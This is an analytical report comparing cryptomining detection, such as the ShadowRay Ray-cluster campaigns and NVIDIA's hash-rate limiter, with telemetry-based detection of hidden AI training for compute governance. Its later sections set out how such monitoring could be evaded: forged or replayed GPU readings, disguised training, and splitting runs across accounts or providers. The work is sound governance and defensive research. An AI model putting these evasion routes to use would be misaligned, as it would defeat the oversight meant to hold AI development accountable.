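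Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, a March 2024 report by a company that sells protection for running software, describes hundreds of compromised clusters in which most machines had GPUs. Oligo says the attackers had at least seven months to use the hardware. The earliest sign of them it found is a remote-access session from September 5, 2023, but the first miner it noticed dates from February 21, 2024, so the miners may have run for much less than seven months. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but it takes those dates from Oligo.

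*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second campaign by different attackers. The two Oligo researchers discovered it in early November 2025 and think it may have begun in September 2024. By November 2025, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report, although some were decoys. One hijacked cluster had over a thousand machines and would cost more than $3 million a year to rent at on-demand prices. Oligo has a commercial reason to stress how sophisticated the attackers were, but it also reproduced parts of their code, so some of its claims can be checked.

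### Unlisted addresses

Detection based on a list of known pools works only if miners contact the pools on it. Miners can evade it by connecting through a relay server that passes messages to the pool, or by running a private pool that nobody else uses. Neither method reduces the hash rate, but both require the operator to rent and maintain a server. A private pool also provides less steady income than a public one, because it earns nothing until one of its own machines finds a block.

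In Xi and colleagues' 2023 trial, MineShark used traffic patterns and active probing to detect much of the mining that the campus's commercial systems had missed. In tests, the traffic patterns also detected most mining sent through relays. Probing is less effective against private pools, because the operator can configure the pool to answer only the operator's own machines.

The Ray attackers took less care to hide, using public pools where anyone could look up their accounts. Oligo Security found that one attacker in 2024 ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a pool, and that the 2025 attackers reached first place in a much smaller one. Their scripts also blocked the addresses of several Monero pools on the hijacked machines to stop other intruders' miners from connecting.

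Oligo responded by reporting the accounts the attackers used to distribute their software. GitLab, a site that hosts program code, removed the first account on November 5, 2025, and by November 10 the attackers were using a new one on GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked that account on November 17, and the attackers replaced it within two hours. The removals may have slowed new infections for a few days, but they did not stop miners that were already running from contacting their pools.

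Blocklists have had more effect on people who mined openly than on attackers. Tekiner and colleagues note that attackers can easily get around the fixed lists in browser extensions. Some website owners had openly mined in their visitors' browsers as an alternative source of funding, and keyword-based blocking made this less common.

### Encrypted messages

Encryption hides a miner's messages to the pool from keyword searches, and it adds almost no overhead because the messages are short and infrequent. The Ray attackers of November 2025 encrypted their messages and sent them to the port that secure websites use, so the traffic resembled ordinary browsing.

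Defenders have turned to packet sizes, timing and active probing, which work without reading the messages. On the campus, encrypted mining lasted nearly four times as long on average as plain-text mining, although the pools that offered encryption may have differed in other ways.

Encryption hid less in the Ray attacks than it could have, because the attackers configured their miners to look up a public Monero pool by name. A DNS log records such a lookup even when the miner encrypts everything it sends afterwards. A victim who compared those logs with an up-to-date list of mining pools could have found the miner without reading its messages.

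### Disguised programs and disabled agents

Security agents inside the machine traditionally look for known files and suspicious programs. Many miners hide from them by packing, which compresses or scrambles a program file so that a scanner searching for familiar text finds none. A study of 1.2 million samples of mining malware, cited by Tekiner and colleagues, found that 30 percent used packing or a similar disguise. The program unpacks itself when it starts, which causes a brief delay but doesn't slow the mining afterward.

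In 2024, some of the Ray attackers' miners ran entirely in memory and never saved a file to disk. In 2025, the attackers named their miners after ordinary system programs, such as a DNS filter. They later added a custom loader that made its system calls directly, bypassing the standard software library where many security products watch for them. Even so, 28 of the 65 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the miner itself.

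Monitoring from the kernel, where CryptoGuard counts system calls, still detects miners that make those calls directly, because every call must reach the kernel. Renaming a miner also does little to hide it from a detector that examines behavior, as Sysdig showed in November 2022 when it caught a miner posing as part of the Linux kernel. However, both methods fail if an intruder switches off the monitoring agent.

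Google responded with a hypervisor scan, introduced in February 2022, that needs no agent. A packed program has to unpack its code in memory before it can run, and renaming the program doesn't change that code. The scan therefore recovers much of the evidence that a disabled agent would have provided, but only on supported machines whose owners have turned it on.

### Disguised instructions

A miner could also try to disguise the hashing itself. Lachtar and colleagues designed a counter that looks for large numbers of rotations, shifts and XORs, but a program can get the same results with other instructions. They therefore added the three types into a single total, so that a miner that replaces rotations with shifts still sets off the alarm. They also tested a version that counts OR instructions, which can be used to build an XOR. Including ORs raised the two hash functions' totals from three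 and three and a half times that of the highest-scoring benchmark to about seven and nine times.

Disguising XORs adds a lot of computation because each one must be replaced with several instructions, and XORs made up 73 percent of the counted instructions in Monero mining. Lachtar and colleagues considered the disguise uneconomical, though they did not measure how much it would slow a miner.

To save time, their detector monitors only programs that run without administrator rights, and it assumes intruders have not obtained those rights. On one cluster that Oligo examined in 2024, a miner was running as administrator, so this detector would have ignored it regardless of how many hashes it computed.

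### Throttling

Throttling weakens the simplest signal, a constantly busy processor. Tekiner and colleagues searched 6,269 websites that contained mining scripts and found that 1,384, or 22 percent, used a setting that leaves 90 percent of the visitor's processor idle. They searched only for that setting, so the share that throttled at all was probably higher. Some of those websites may have mined with their visitors' consent and throttled to keep their pages usable. Lachtar and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe a 30 percent reduction as typical. Gangwal and colleagues report that some malware on personal computers stops mining while the owner is using the machine.

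CPU use is still an unreliable sign of mining, so researchers have examined what the processor computes instead. Lachtar and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on a wider range of instructions, including loads and multiplications, to catch miners too slow to reach their alarm threshold. The best one found every miner running at 5 percent of full speed, with a false-positive rate below 2 percent. Another found nearly as many but flagged 40 percent of harmless programs. The dataset had only 272 samples, so even the best result is a rough estimate. CryptoGuard, which counts system calls, also detected throttled miners in laboratory tests.

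Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the 2025 Ray attackers limited their CPU use to about 60 percent to avoid detection. The code they reproduce supports part of this, since it counted the processors in a cluster and requested 60 percent of them for mining. But their report also shows hijacked clusters at 99 or 100 percent CPU use, and in one cluster of more than a thousand machines, 60 percent of the cluster was running at 100 percent. The attackers may have limited the number of processors they took and run each of those at full speed. Average CPU use across the cluster would then be moderate even though many individual machines were at full load. Rival miners may explain some of the other high readings, because several groups were competing for the same clusters.

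The attackers' other scripts undermined any benefit from restraint. They killed rival miners by name and any program that used more than 25 percent of the CPU, which often included the victims' own work. Defenders have tried the same kind of crude test against miners, and it also mistakes legitimate work for mining. A company whose AI jobs keep failing has more reason to investigate than one whose processors are busier than usual. Lumelsky and Elbaz also don't compare how long restrained and unrestrained miners survived, so restraint may not have helped the attackers at all.

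The investigators say the attackers also hid GPU mining. On one cluster, Ray's control panel showed 0 percent GPU use while programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. The investigators interpret this as a hidden miner, though an AI model that is loaded but idle could produce the same readings. The stronger evidence is that the attackers later installed mining software designed for GPUs.

### The arithmetic of running slowly

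A mining pool pays for hashes, so a miner's hourly income is proportional to its speed. A miner that would earn k dollars an hour at full speed, but runs at a fraction u of that speed for T hours before it is shut down, earns k × u × T dollars in total. If it would last T₁ hours at full speed, throttling increases its total income only when T is greater than T₁/u.

A miner running at 60 percent of full speed earns 40 percent less per hour, so it must run more than about 1.67 times as long (1/0.6) to earn more in total. If defenders would have stopped it after five days at full speed, it must run for more than eight days and eight hours.

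| Speed | Income given up per hour | Survival needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 1.33 times as long |
| 60% | 40% | 1.67 times as long |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times as long |
| 25% | 75% | 4 times as long |
| 10% | 90% | 10 times as long |
| 5% | 95% | 20 times as long |

Likewise, if a miner faces a constant chance of discovery each day, running at 60 percent of full speed earns more overall only if it cuts that chance by more than 40 percent, for example from 20 percent a day to less than 12. Throttling can only reduce the risk that comes from a busy processor. If most discoveries come from address lists, unexpected bills or rival intruders, a slower miner may not last much longer than a fast one.

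The victim's bill is especially likely to expose intruders who order new machines. Throttling the miner doesn't lower the bill, because providers generally charge for a virtual machine by the hour, whether or not its processor is busy. The Ray attackers avoided this problem by using machines the victims were already paying for.

An intruder can tolerate lost income more easily than a paying miner, because the intruder has almost no hourly costs. Suppose a machine costs $1.00 an hour and mining on it at full speed earns $1.20, so a paying miner makes 20 cents an hour. At 60 percent speed, income falls to 72 cents. An intruder keeps all of it, while the paying miner loses 28 cents an hour, and going undetected for longer only increases the loss. The paying miner has to run at more than 83 percent of full speed to make any profit.

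At real prices, a paying miner does worse than this. Gangwal and colleagues explain that mining without specialized hardware is unprofitable for anyone who pays for the electricity, and Microsoft found that renting cloud machines costs more than mining on them earns. A customer who never intends to pay is in nearly the same position as an intruder, but the free credit or the first unpaid invoice sets a deadline. Over 30 days, a miner running at 60 percent earns as much as a full-speed miner earns in 18 days. Throttling therefore makes sense only for a customer who expects that the provider would intervene before day 18 if they mined at full speed.

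Lachtar and colleagues argue that severe throttling would make cryptojacking unprofitable. They estimate an income of $32.78 an hour at full speed, $16.39 at half speed and $1.64 at 5 percent, in proportion to speed. The full-speed figure is far too large for one ordinary computer, because it would make renting machines to mine very lucrative. It probably covers many machines or is a mistake. The conclusion also doesn't follow for an intruder, who still makes money at 5 percent speed. Twenty machines at that speed earn as much as one at full speed, so the intruder's income depends on how easily they can take over more machines.

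### More accounts and less-watched services

To get around quotas, miners spread their orders across several accounts, regions or services, as in the attacks that Microsoft reported in 2023 and the AWS campaign of November 2025. This does not reduce hashing speed, but the intruder needs more stolen credentials, and each additional account gives someone another chance to notice the mining.

Providers responded by comparing accounts, as AWS did when it recognized the 2025 campaign. This recovers some of the signal that limits on individual accounts no longer provide. It also means that a mistake can affect more accounts. Railway, for example, blamed its suspension in May 2026 on an automated action across many accounts. Mining can still go undetected on services that a detector doesn't cover.

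The Ray attackers ran their miners on clusters that the victims had already ordered, so they did not have to request a quota increase, start a machine or choose an unusual region. The account records would have looked the same with or without the miners.

### NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate limiter

In 2021 the chip designer NVIDIA tried to recognize mining on the graphics card itself. Gamers were struggling to buy its GeForce cards, partly because miners wanted them too. On February 18, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that NVIDIA would halve how fast its new RTX 3060 card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would recognize the mining calculation and slow it down. NVIDIA also launched a separate line of processors for professional miners, so the limiter helped it sell to gamers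 and miners separately.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, and its mining limit failed within about three weeks. NVIDIA had released a developer driver that "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limit in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. NVIDIA restored the limit with a later driver. In May 2021 it reduced the mining speed of other GeForce cards too, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). The limiter, by then known as Lite Hash Rate, eventually covered every card in the RTX 30 series except the RTX 3090.

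Outside developers then weakened Nvidia's hash rate limit in stages. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) describes a partial workaround from August 2021 and a full one for most cards from May 2022.

| Date | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|
| February 25, 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale at about half its full mining speed |
| Mid-March 2021 | NVIDIA's own driver removes the limit in some configurations |
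| May 2021 | NVIDIA limits other GeForce cards |
| August 2021 | The mining company NiceHash recovers 70% of full speed |
| May 7, 2022 | NiceHash recovers 100% on most cards |
| May 19, 2022 | NiceHash recovers 90% on the two remaining models |

Independent testers confirmed the full recovery, according to TechPowerUp. The last two models used a third version of the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that this version had nearly been defeated too, only twelve days after the others. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

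For about a year, the limiter reduced what most new cards could earn. It suited the miners it targeted, who had bought their cards and paid for their electricity, because a card at half speed earned half as much and the miner still had to recover its purchase price. Breaking the limit was therefore valuable. Going from 50 to 70 percent of full speed raised a miner's income by 40 percent, and reaching full speed doubled it.

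Other miners used the capacity that the limiter held back, since it slowed only the kind of mining it recognized. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes software that used about 70 percent of a card's capacity to mine Ethereum and the remaining 30 percent to mine a second currency. Gangwal and colleagues had predicted that running other calculations alongside mining would reduce a miner's profit, but the reduction is much smaller when the other calculation also earns money.

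The limiter was also easy to experiment on. Developers could buy a card, try as many ways around the limit as they liked at home, and see from the hash rate whether each one worked. A failed attempt only left the card slow, and they could distribute a successful method to every owner as a software update. A miner testing a cloud provider's detector gets less feedback and may lose the account with each failure.

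## Recognizing AI training from hardware readings

NVIDIA's limiter ran in the graphics card's driver, but a cloud provider that wanted to recognize AI training would have to judge mostly from telemetry, such as how much power a customer's chips draw and how busy they are. Researchers have tested this approach much less than mining detection, and the most direct tests date from 2026.

### What providers already collect

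Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial cloud providers, large and small. The interviews suggested that providers often already collect readings from customers' machines and use them to understand workloads and improve their services. Heim and colleagues also read several providers' privacy policies and sorted the data providers collect by how closely it describes the customer's work.

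| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Readings for a whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service running | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings for one machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
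| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally can't see it |

Billing records alone are enough to rule out most customers. From them a provider can estimate a customer's compute budget, the most operations that the customer could have performed:

budget = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented × share of peak speed reached

A customer who rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. That is less than 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold in the former US executive order, so the provider can rule this customer out without looking at any telemetry.

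The estimate is less exact for customers near the threshold. Heim and colleagues calculated that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 leading accelerators 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. With chips that peak at 10^15 operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough, so the result depends heavily on the assumed peak speed.

A budget also sets only an upper limit on any single job. The same chips could have trained one large model or several small ones, or only run models that answer users' questions. The provider needs workload classification to tell these cases apart.

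Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run in 2024 to have several recognizable features: fairly constant use of tens of thousands of accelerators, regular patterns of data exchange between machines, and little contact with the outside internet. These expectations were reasonable, but the researchers had not measured such a run.

### Declaring a job and checking it

Heim and colleagues propose that the provider first list the hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The list might be short because providers tend to specialize. The provider then runs or simulates different jobs on each configuration, records the readings, and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier.

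When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. While the job runs, the provider compares the customer's answer with the classifier's result. If the two don't match, or the result is inconclusive, the provider investigates. It might ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank does about a suspicious payment.

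A customer's declaration of its workload makes classification easier, because the classifier only has to check whether the readings fit one claim. It also lets honest customers explain unusual work in advance, which Raisup had no chance to do before DigitalOcean's detector shut down its machines.

The evidence for the classifier itself was thin in 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Heim and colleagues cited research on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators. Classifiers trained on it were 95 percent accurate at telling ten model architectures apart, which is a different problem from separating training from inference.

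Heim and colleagues also doubted that such results would hold up in a working data center. Researchers had mostly run the labeled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and on only a few hardware configurations. They warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high because a provider could wrongly report a customer to a regulator. If 200 customers used the listed hardware and none was training a reportable model, a false-positive rate of 5 percent would wrongly flag about ten of them.

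### Nine readings, once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tests whether a few basic readings are enough to distinguish training from all other workloads. The readings come from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which reports the state of a GPU and works on every NVIDIA model from roughly the past decade. Collecting them does not measurably slow the customer's work.

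The researchers recorded nine values once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to NVIDIA's B200 data center chip. They measured how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, the speeds of the processor and memory clocks, and the data flowing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

| Kind of run | Number of runs |
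|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 |
| Training, disguised as other work | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

They divided each recording into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each. Some described the level of a reading, such as average power, and others its rhythm, such as how closely the power draw resembled its value five or ten seconds earlier. A classifier made up of many decision trees then predicted whether each window came from training.

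The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of the windows correctly, with a precision of 97.4 percent, a recall of 98.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. Windows from the same run never appeared in both the training and test data. When Rahman and Tajdari excluded a whole workload from the training data, using only undisguised runs, the average accuracy on the excluded workload was 97.6 percent. Accuracy was still about 98 percent with five-second windows, so the method doesn't depend on long observation.

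A logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up the statistics with fixed weights, was less accurate, at 90 percent. This suggests that the classifier depends on combinations of readings, such as varying power with flat memory use.

The results also carried over to new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, using undisguised runs, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate whichever model they held out. Gangwal and colleagues' mining signatures, by contrast, did not carry over to a different processor. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier seems to have carried over because its training data was varied, since classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 percent on data center GPUs.

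Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on disguises it had not seen in training. It caught most of them, but only 43 to 87 percent in the hardest round.

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors limits on AI training. Its researchers have proposed an international agreement that would restrict or prohibit training above certain compute thresholds. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines how rival states could check compliance with an arms-control-style agreement. The institute therefore has an interest in finding that detection works. Tajdari, who contributed equally to the study, is at the University of Virginia. The two published the code for their workloads and invited other researchers to defeat the classifier, so outsiders can at least check the claims.

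### Why training leaves a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a forward pass, the model calculates a prediction from its input. Inference uses only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, and an optimizer update, which changes the parameters.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, not counting the parameter update. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. A developer can spread that energy over time or do less training but cannot remove the difference without giving up the parameter updates.

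The argument is sound, but a provider can't apply it directly because it doesn't know how many tokens a customer has processed. A GPU running inference at full load may draw as much power as one that is training, while processing about three times as many tokens in the same time.

Rahman and Tajdari had a similar problem when they tried to recognize training by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They measured 286 non-training configurations, mostly inference, on an H100 data center GPU. Of these, 101 (35 percent) fell within the range typical of training, so a fixed threshold would have flagged them. However, Rahman and Tajdari had chosen the configurations as difficult cases.

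The classifier therefore needs to recognize how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a version that first decides whether the work is AI, using every statistic, because the levels of power draw and memory use help with this decision. It then decides whether AI work is training or inference, using only the shape and rhythm of the readings. Leaving out the absolute levels makes it less likely to mistake a property of one GPU model for a sign of training.

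In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) examined the rhythm in far more detail. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training.

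The classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was the most distinctive part of training. It appears in the recording as a short dip in GPU power, probably because its speed depends on the memory rather than the processor.

Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz (20,000 cycles a second), and accuracy barely changed with only one sample in 256, which is still about 39,000 samples a second. A monitor that takes one reading a second cannot properly follow any cycle shorter than two seconds, so it would miss the dips in many training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier probably relies on slower changes and on averages.

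Gargiulo and Kulp chose their settings so that every recording of training contained at least one complete optimizer update. A run with updates more than five seconds apart would need longer recordings. They used a single GPU, and their largest model had 21 billion parameters. Their result supports the claim that training leaves a physical trace, but they used a different signal, so it does not replicate the NVML study, which no independent team seems to have repeated.

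### From test runs to a data center

Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06 percent is lower than the 5 percent that worried Heim and colleagues, but it applies to each 30-second window. A GPU that runs inference all day produces 5,760 overlapping windows, and at that rate about 176 of them would be misclassified as training. A provider could ignore isolated alarms, much as MineShark does with network connections. This works if the errors are scattered, but not if they come mostly from a few customers whose inference software resembles training, because those customers would trigger alarms all day.

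Precision would also change with the share of windows that come from training. The published precision and recall imply that this share was slightly more than half in the test set. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 78 percent if one window in ten came from training and to about 25 percent if one in a hundred did. A provider can raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, as Rahman and Tajdari suggest, but it would then miss more training. They expect regulators to prefer a lower threshold.

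Rahman and Tajdari also ran all the innocent workloads themselves. They acknowledge leaving out several common kinds of work, including services that answer many users at once, large data-processing jobs and predictive analytics. Omitting the multi-user services is the most worrying, because they are a typical use of large GPU clusters and the one a provider would most need to distinguish from training.

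The 1,404 runs were also short, taking about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. A frontier training run can last for months and may stop and restart many times. Some of the classifier's statistics describe how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds of a run, so a provider that began monitoring later could not compute them.

The largest gap in the evidence is the small scale of the tests. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on at most eight GPUs, all in one machine, whereas a run of 10^26 operations would occupy thousands of machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain recognizable because the machines have to exchange so much data, and in their tests, disguised training was easier to detect on several GPUs than on one. They say the classifier learned to recognize traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between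 GPUs. None of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier could only have detected that traffic through its effects on other readings.

Even a perfect classifier for single machines would not show whether a thousand machines were training one model or a thousand separate models. The provider would also have to examine the traffic between the machines, which Heim and colleagues list among the data that providers already collect.

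The study also covered only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chips from AMD or Huawei, or the chips that Google and Amazon design and offer.

The evidence on telling training from mining is weaker still. Only 36 of the 1,404 runs were mining, and the published error rates combine them with other kinds of work. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports a much clearer difference on a single L40S, another data center GPU, where a synthetic training job drew 349 watts and an imitation miner drew 87. Measured GPU utilization stayed at 0 percent throughout the mining test.

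That gap is probably misleading. An unthrottled miner would probably not leave three quarters of the GPU's power unused. The researchers attribute the reading of 0 percent to mining code that the counter doesn't register, but the imitation miner may have given the GPU very little work. Their training job was also just a repeated matrix multiplication, so it lacked the rhythm that distinguishes training from inference.

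In the same experiment, a program that attacks memory by accessing it repeatedly kept the GPU as busy as the training job did, according to the utilization reading, but drew only 237 watts. The two would have looked like the same kind of work from utilization alone.

### Whether the readings are genuine

Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. They checked that NVML reports power accurately by comparing it with a smart plug that measured the electricity drawn by a whole desktop computer. For undisguised workloads, a 1-watt rise in the GPU's reported power matched a rise of about 0.97 watts at the plug, which shows that the reading is accurate when nobody interferes with it.

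A developer who might want to interfere with the readings could be a cloud customer, who controls the software in the rented virtual machine but not the hypervisor or the hardware. The provider can therefore take its own readings, but only if its software reads the GPU directly, because the customer could falsify the readings of a monitoring program inside the virtual machine or switch it off.

A company that owns its data center controls everything in it. This case matters because Heim and colleagues found that some leading AI developers run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with large providers. To monitor such a company, Rahman and Tajdari would require hardware that protects the readings at their source, signs them so that nobody can replace them in transit, and ensures that the monitoring software is the approved version.

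Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current GPUs lack such protection and that someone with enough control over the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp add that an operator could record the readings of a permitted job and play them back while a hidden one runs. A better classifier would not help, because the readings it received would be real but would come from the wrong job.

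The current probe does not use the operator's software, but somebody has to attach it to the hardware, protect it from interference and probably keep monitoring it on site. A provider could pay to do this in its own data center, while an outside inspector would need the owner's permission to enter.

Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted readings. A checker sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives late if the GPU is busy with something else. They tested four kinds of puzzle:

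- A hash search like the one miners perform.
- A long calculation whose steps have to be done in order.
- Multiplications of large matrices, the operation that makes up most of the computation in AI.
- A hash that requires access to 60 gigabytes of random data stored in the GPU's memory.

The memory puzzle produced the clearest signal. If the operator moves the puzzle's random data to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU takes at least a third of a second longer to answer. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on an H100, the GPU's memory could not hold both the model and the random data, and they could detect this from the delay.

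The first three kinds of puzzle ran continuously, increased power use, and slowed the language model that shared the GPU. The memory puzzle ran only at random moments and barely affected speed, but it permanently occupied 60 gigabytes, most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training, but Monfared and colleagues tested both training and inference and did not try to distinguish them. They also gave no false-positive or miss rates and left the choice of thresholds to future work. A slow answer shows that something is using the GPU, but a miner could cause the same delay as an AI model. The method might therefore help check a claim that a GPU is idle, but not a claim about what it is computing.

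### Checking the size of a model

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the GPU's performance counters to check the size of a model during inference. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it reads 24 counters for each small program the GPU runs and identifies kinds of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. They consider its task related to theirs but warn that the accuracy figures are not comparable.

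The tests in the researchers' published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, address the narrower question of whether a model is at least, or at most, a claimed size. The method searches for a model that would violate the claim but still fit the counts. The researchers set the claimed limit 25 percent above or below the true size and checked whether the method reached the right answer. They also tried to hide a model's size by splitting its matrix multiplications into smaller ones.

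A check like this would fit the process Heim and colleagues propose, in which a customer declares a job and the provider verifies the declaration. But the code tests only inference, so it offers no evidence that the counters can distinguish inference from training.

Slowdown is another obstacle. Rahman and Tajdari report that collecting the counts adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. On ordinary processors, reading performance counters to find miners adds almost no overhead. The difference is probably due to the tool, which NVIDIA made for programmers to study their code in detail. A provider could use it for a brief spot check but not for continuous monitoring.

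### How much the readings reveal

The nine NVML readings do not record the content of a customer's computation, and a provider that collected them from the hypervisor would not have to search the customer's memory the way Google's mining scanner does. The readings still reveal something about the customer's business. For example, the amount of memory in use gives a rough idea of a model's size, and Heim and colleagues warn that some readings of this kind could expose details of a customer's data.

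Faster measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from GPUs, such as magnetic fields, to recover the architecture and even the parameters of neural networks. A provider that took thousands of readings a second instead of one might recognize training more reliably, but someone could try to reconstruct the customer's model from those recordings.

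## What carries over from mining to AI training, and what does not

Researchers who study how to recognize AI training seldom mention mining. The closest published comparison seems to be a few sentences by Rahman and Tajdari, who call the detection of covert mining a "conceptually very similar" problem. They cite an experiment with performance counters by Gangwal and colleagues, who predicted that a miner could evade a classifier only by giving up income. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer who disguises training likewise loses speed.

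AI governance researchers more often compare cloud providers to banks. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US providers follow rules like those that require banks to identify their clients, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Heim and colleagues built on this comparison in 2024. Banking is a useful guide to identity checks and reporting duties, but a bank can see the amount and recipient of every payment, while a cloud provider, like a mining detector, has to infer what a customer is doing from indirect signs. Nobody seems to have worked out the mining comparison at length, so the analysis has to combine separate research on mining detection and AI training.

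### A forbidden activity and a lawful one

A provider that bans mining only needs to know whether a customer is mining, because any amount breaks the contract, even on one small machine. Training a model is lawful, and providers sell machines for it. The reporting rule in the former US Executive Order 14110 applied only to runs above 10^26 operations, so even a perfect training detector would mostly have found customers with nothing to report. The provider would also have had to work out how much compute each run used.

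Estimates of that amount can be far off. The figure of 60,000 H100 chips that Heim and colleagues give for a run of 10^26 operations, for example, looks too high. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, so at 34 percent of that speed for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) the chips would perform:

60,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

The customer would therefore exceed the threshold by about 60 percent. The published figure would be right if the chips peaked at 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, or if they ran at 21 percent of peak speed instead of 34. A provider that investigated only customers with 60,000 chips or more would miss one who exceeded the threshold with 40,000. Mining detectors don't have this problem because the rule against mining has no threshold.

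A threshold also gives developers, unlike miners, a way to evade the rule. A miner who spreads the work over ten accounts breaks the rules in all ten, but a developer who divides a training run into ten parts may have ten jobs that each fall below the reporting line. Similarly, US banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers divide their money between accounts or days to avoid a report. Bank regulators call this structuring, and it is now a crime in the US.

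*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists splitting work among several accounts, providers or clusters as one way to defeat workload classification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a provider's apparently unrelated customers may all work for one developer, who could also split the job into stages and run them one after another.

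Heim and colleagues think structuring, or splitting a run among providers to stay below a threshold, would be impractical for the largest runs. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next one among about ten providers. Few companies have enough suitable chips. The argument is weaker for runs that only slightly exceed the threshold. A developer who needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations could stay below a threshold of 10^26 by using two providers.

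Seferis and Fist argue that structuring is detectable using data that providers could realistically collect. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this works only if each provider can recognize training on its own machines. The providers would also have to share information, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another.

Experience detecting miners carries over within a single provider. Google and AWS already look for abuse that spans several accounts, and a provider could search the same way for several customers secretly training one model.

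### Confirming an alarm

MineShark probed mining pools, but a training run has no public server to probe, so a provider has to ask the customer or look for further evidence inside its own data center.

Asking customers what they are running should work better with AI developers than with miners. A miner who admits to mining loses the account, whereas a developer who admits to training has to file a report at most. Large AI customers are also companies with named staff, contracts and reputations, and they can explain a project in detail when they make the declaration that Heim and colleagues propose.

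The difficult case is a customer who falsely denies training a model. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider will struggle to verify customers' stated plans, partly because running a popular model can take as much computing power as training one. They suggest that providers start with the type of cluster, the way its GPUs are networked and the hours of use, all of which appear in the customer's order. A provider can tell from these facts what the customer could do with the cluster, but not what the customer is doing with it.

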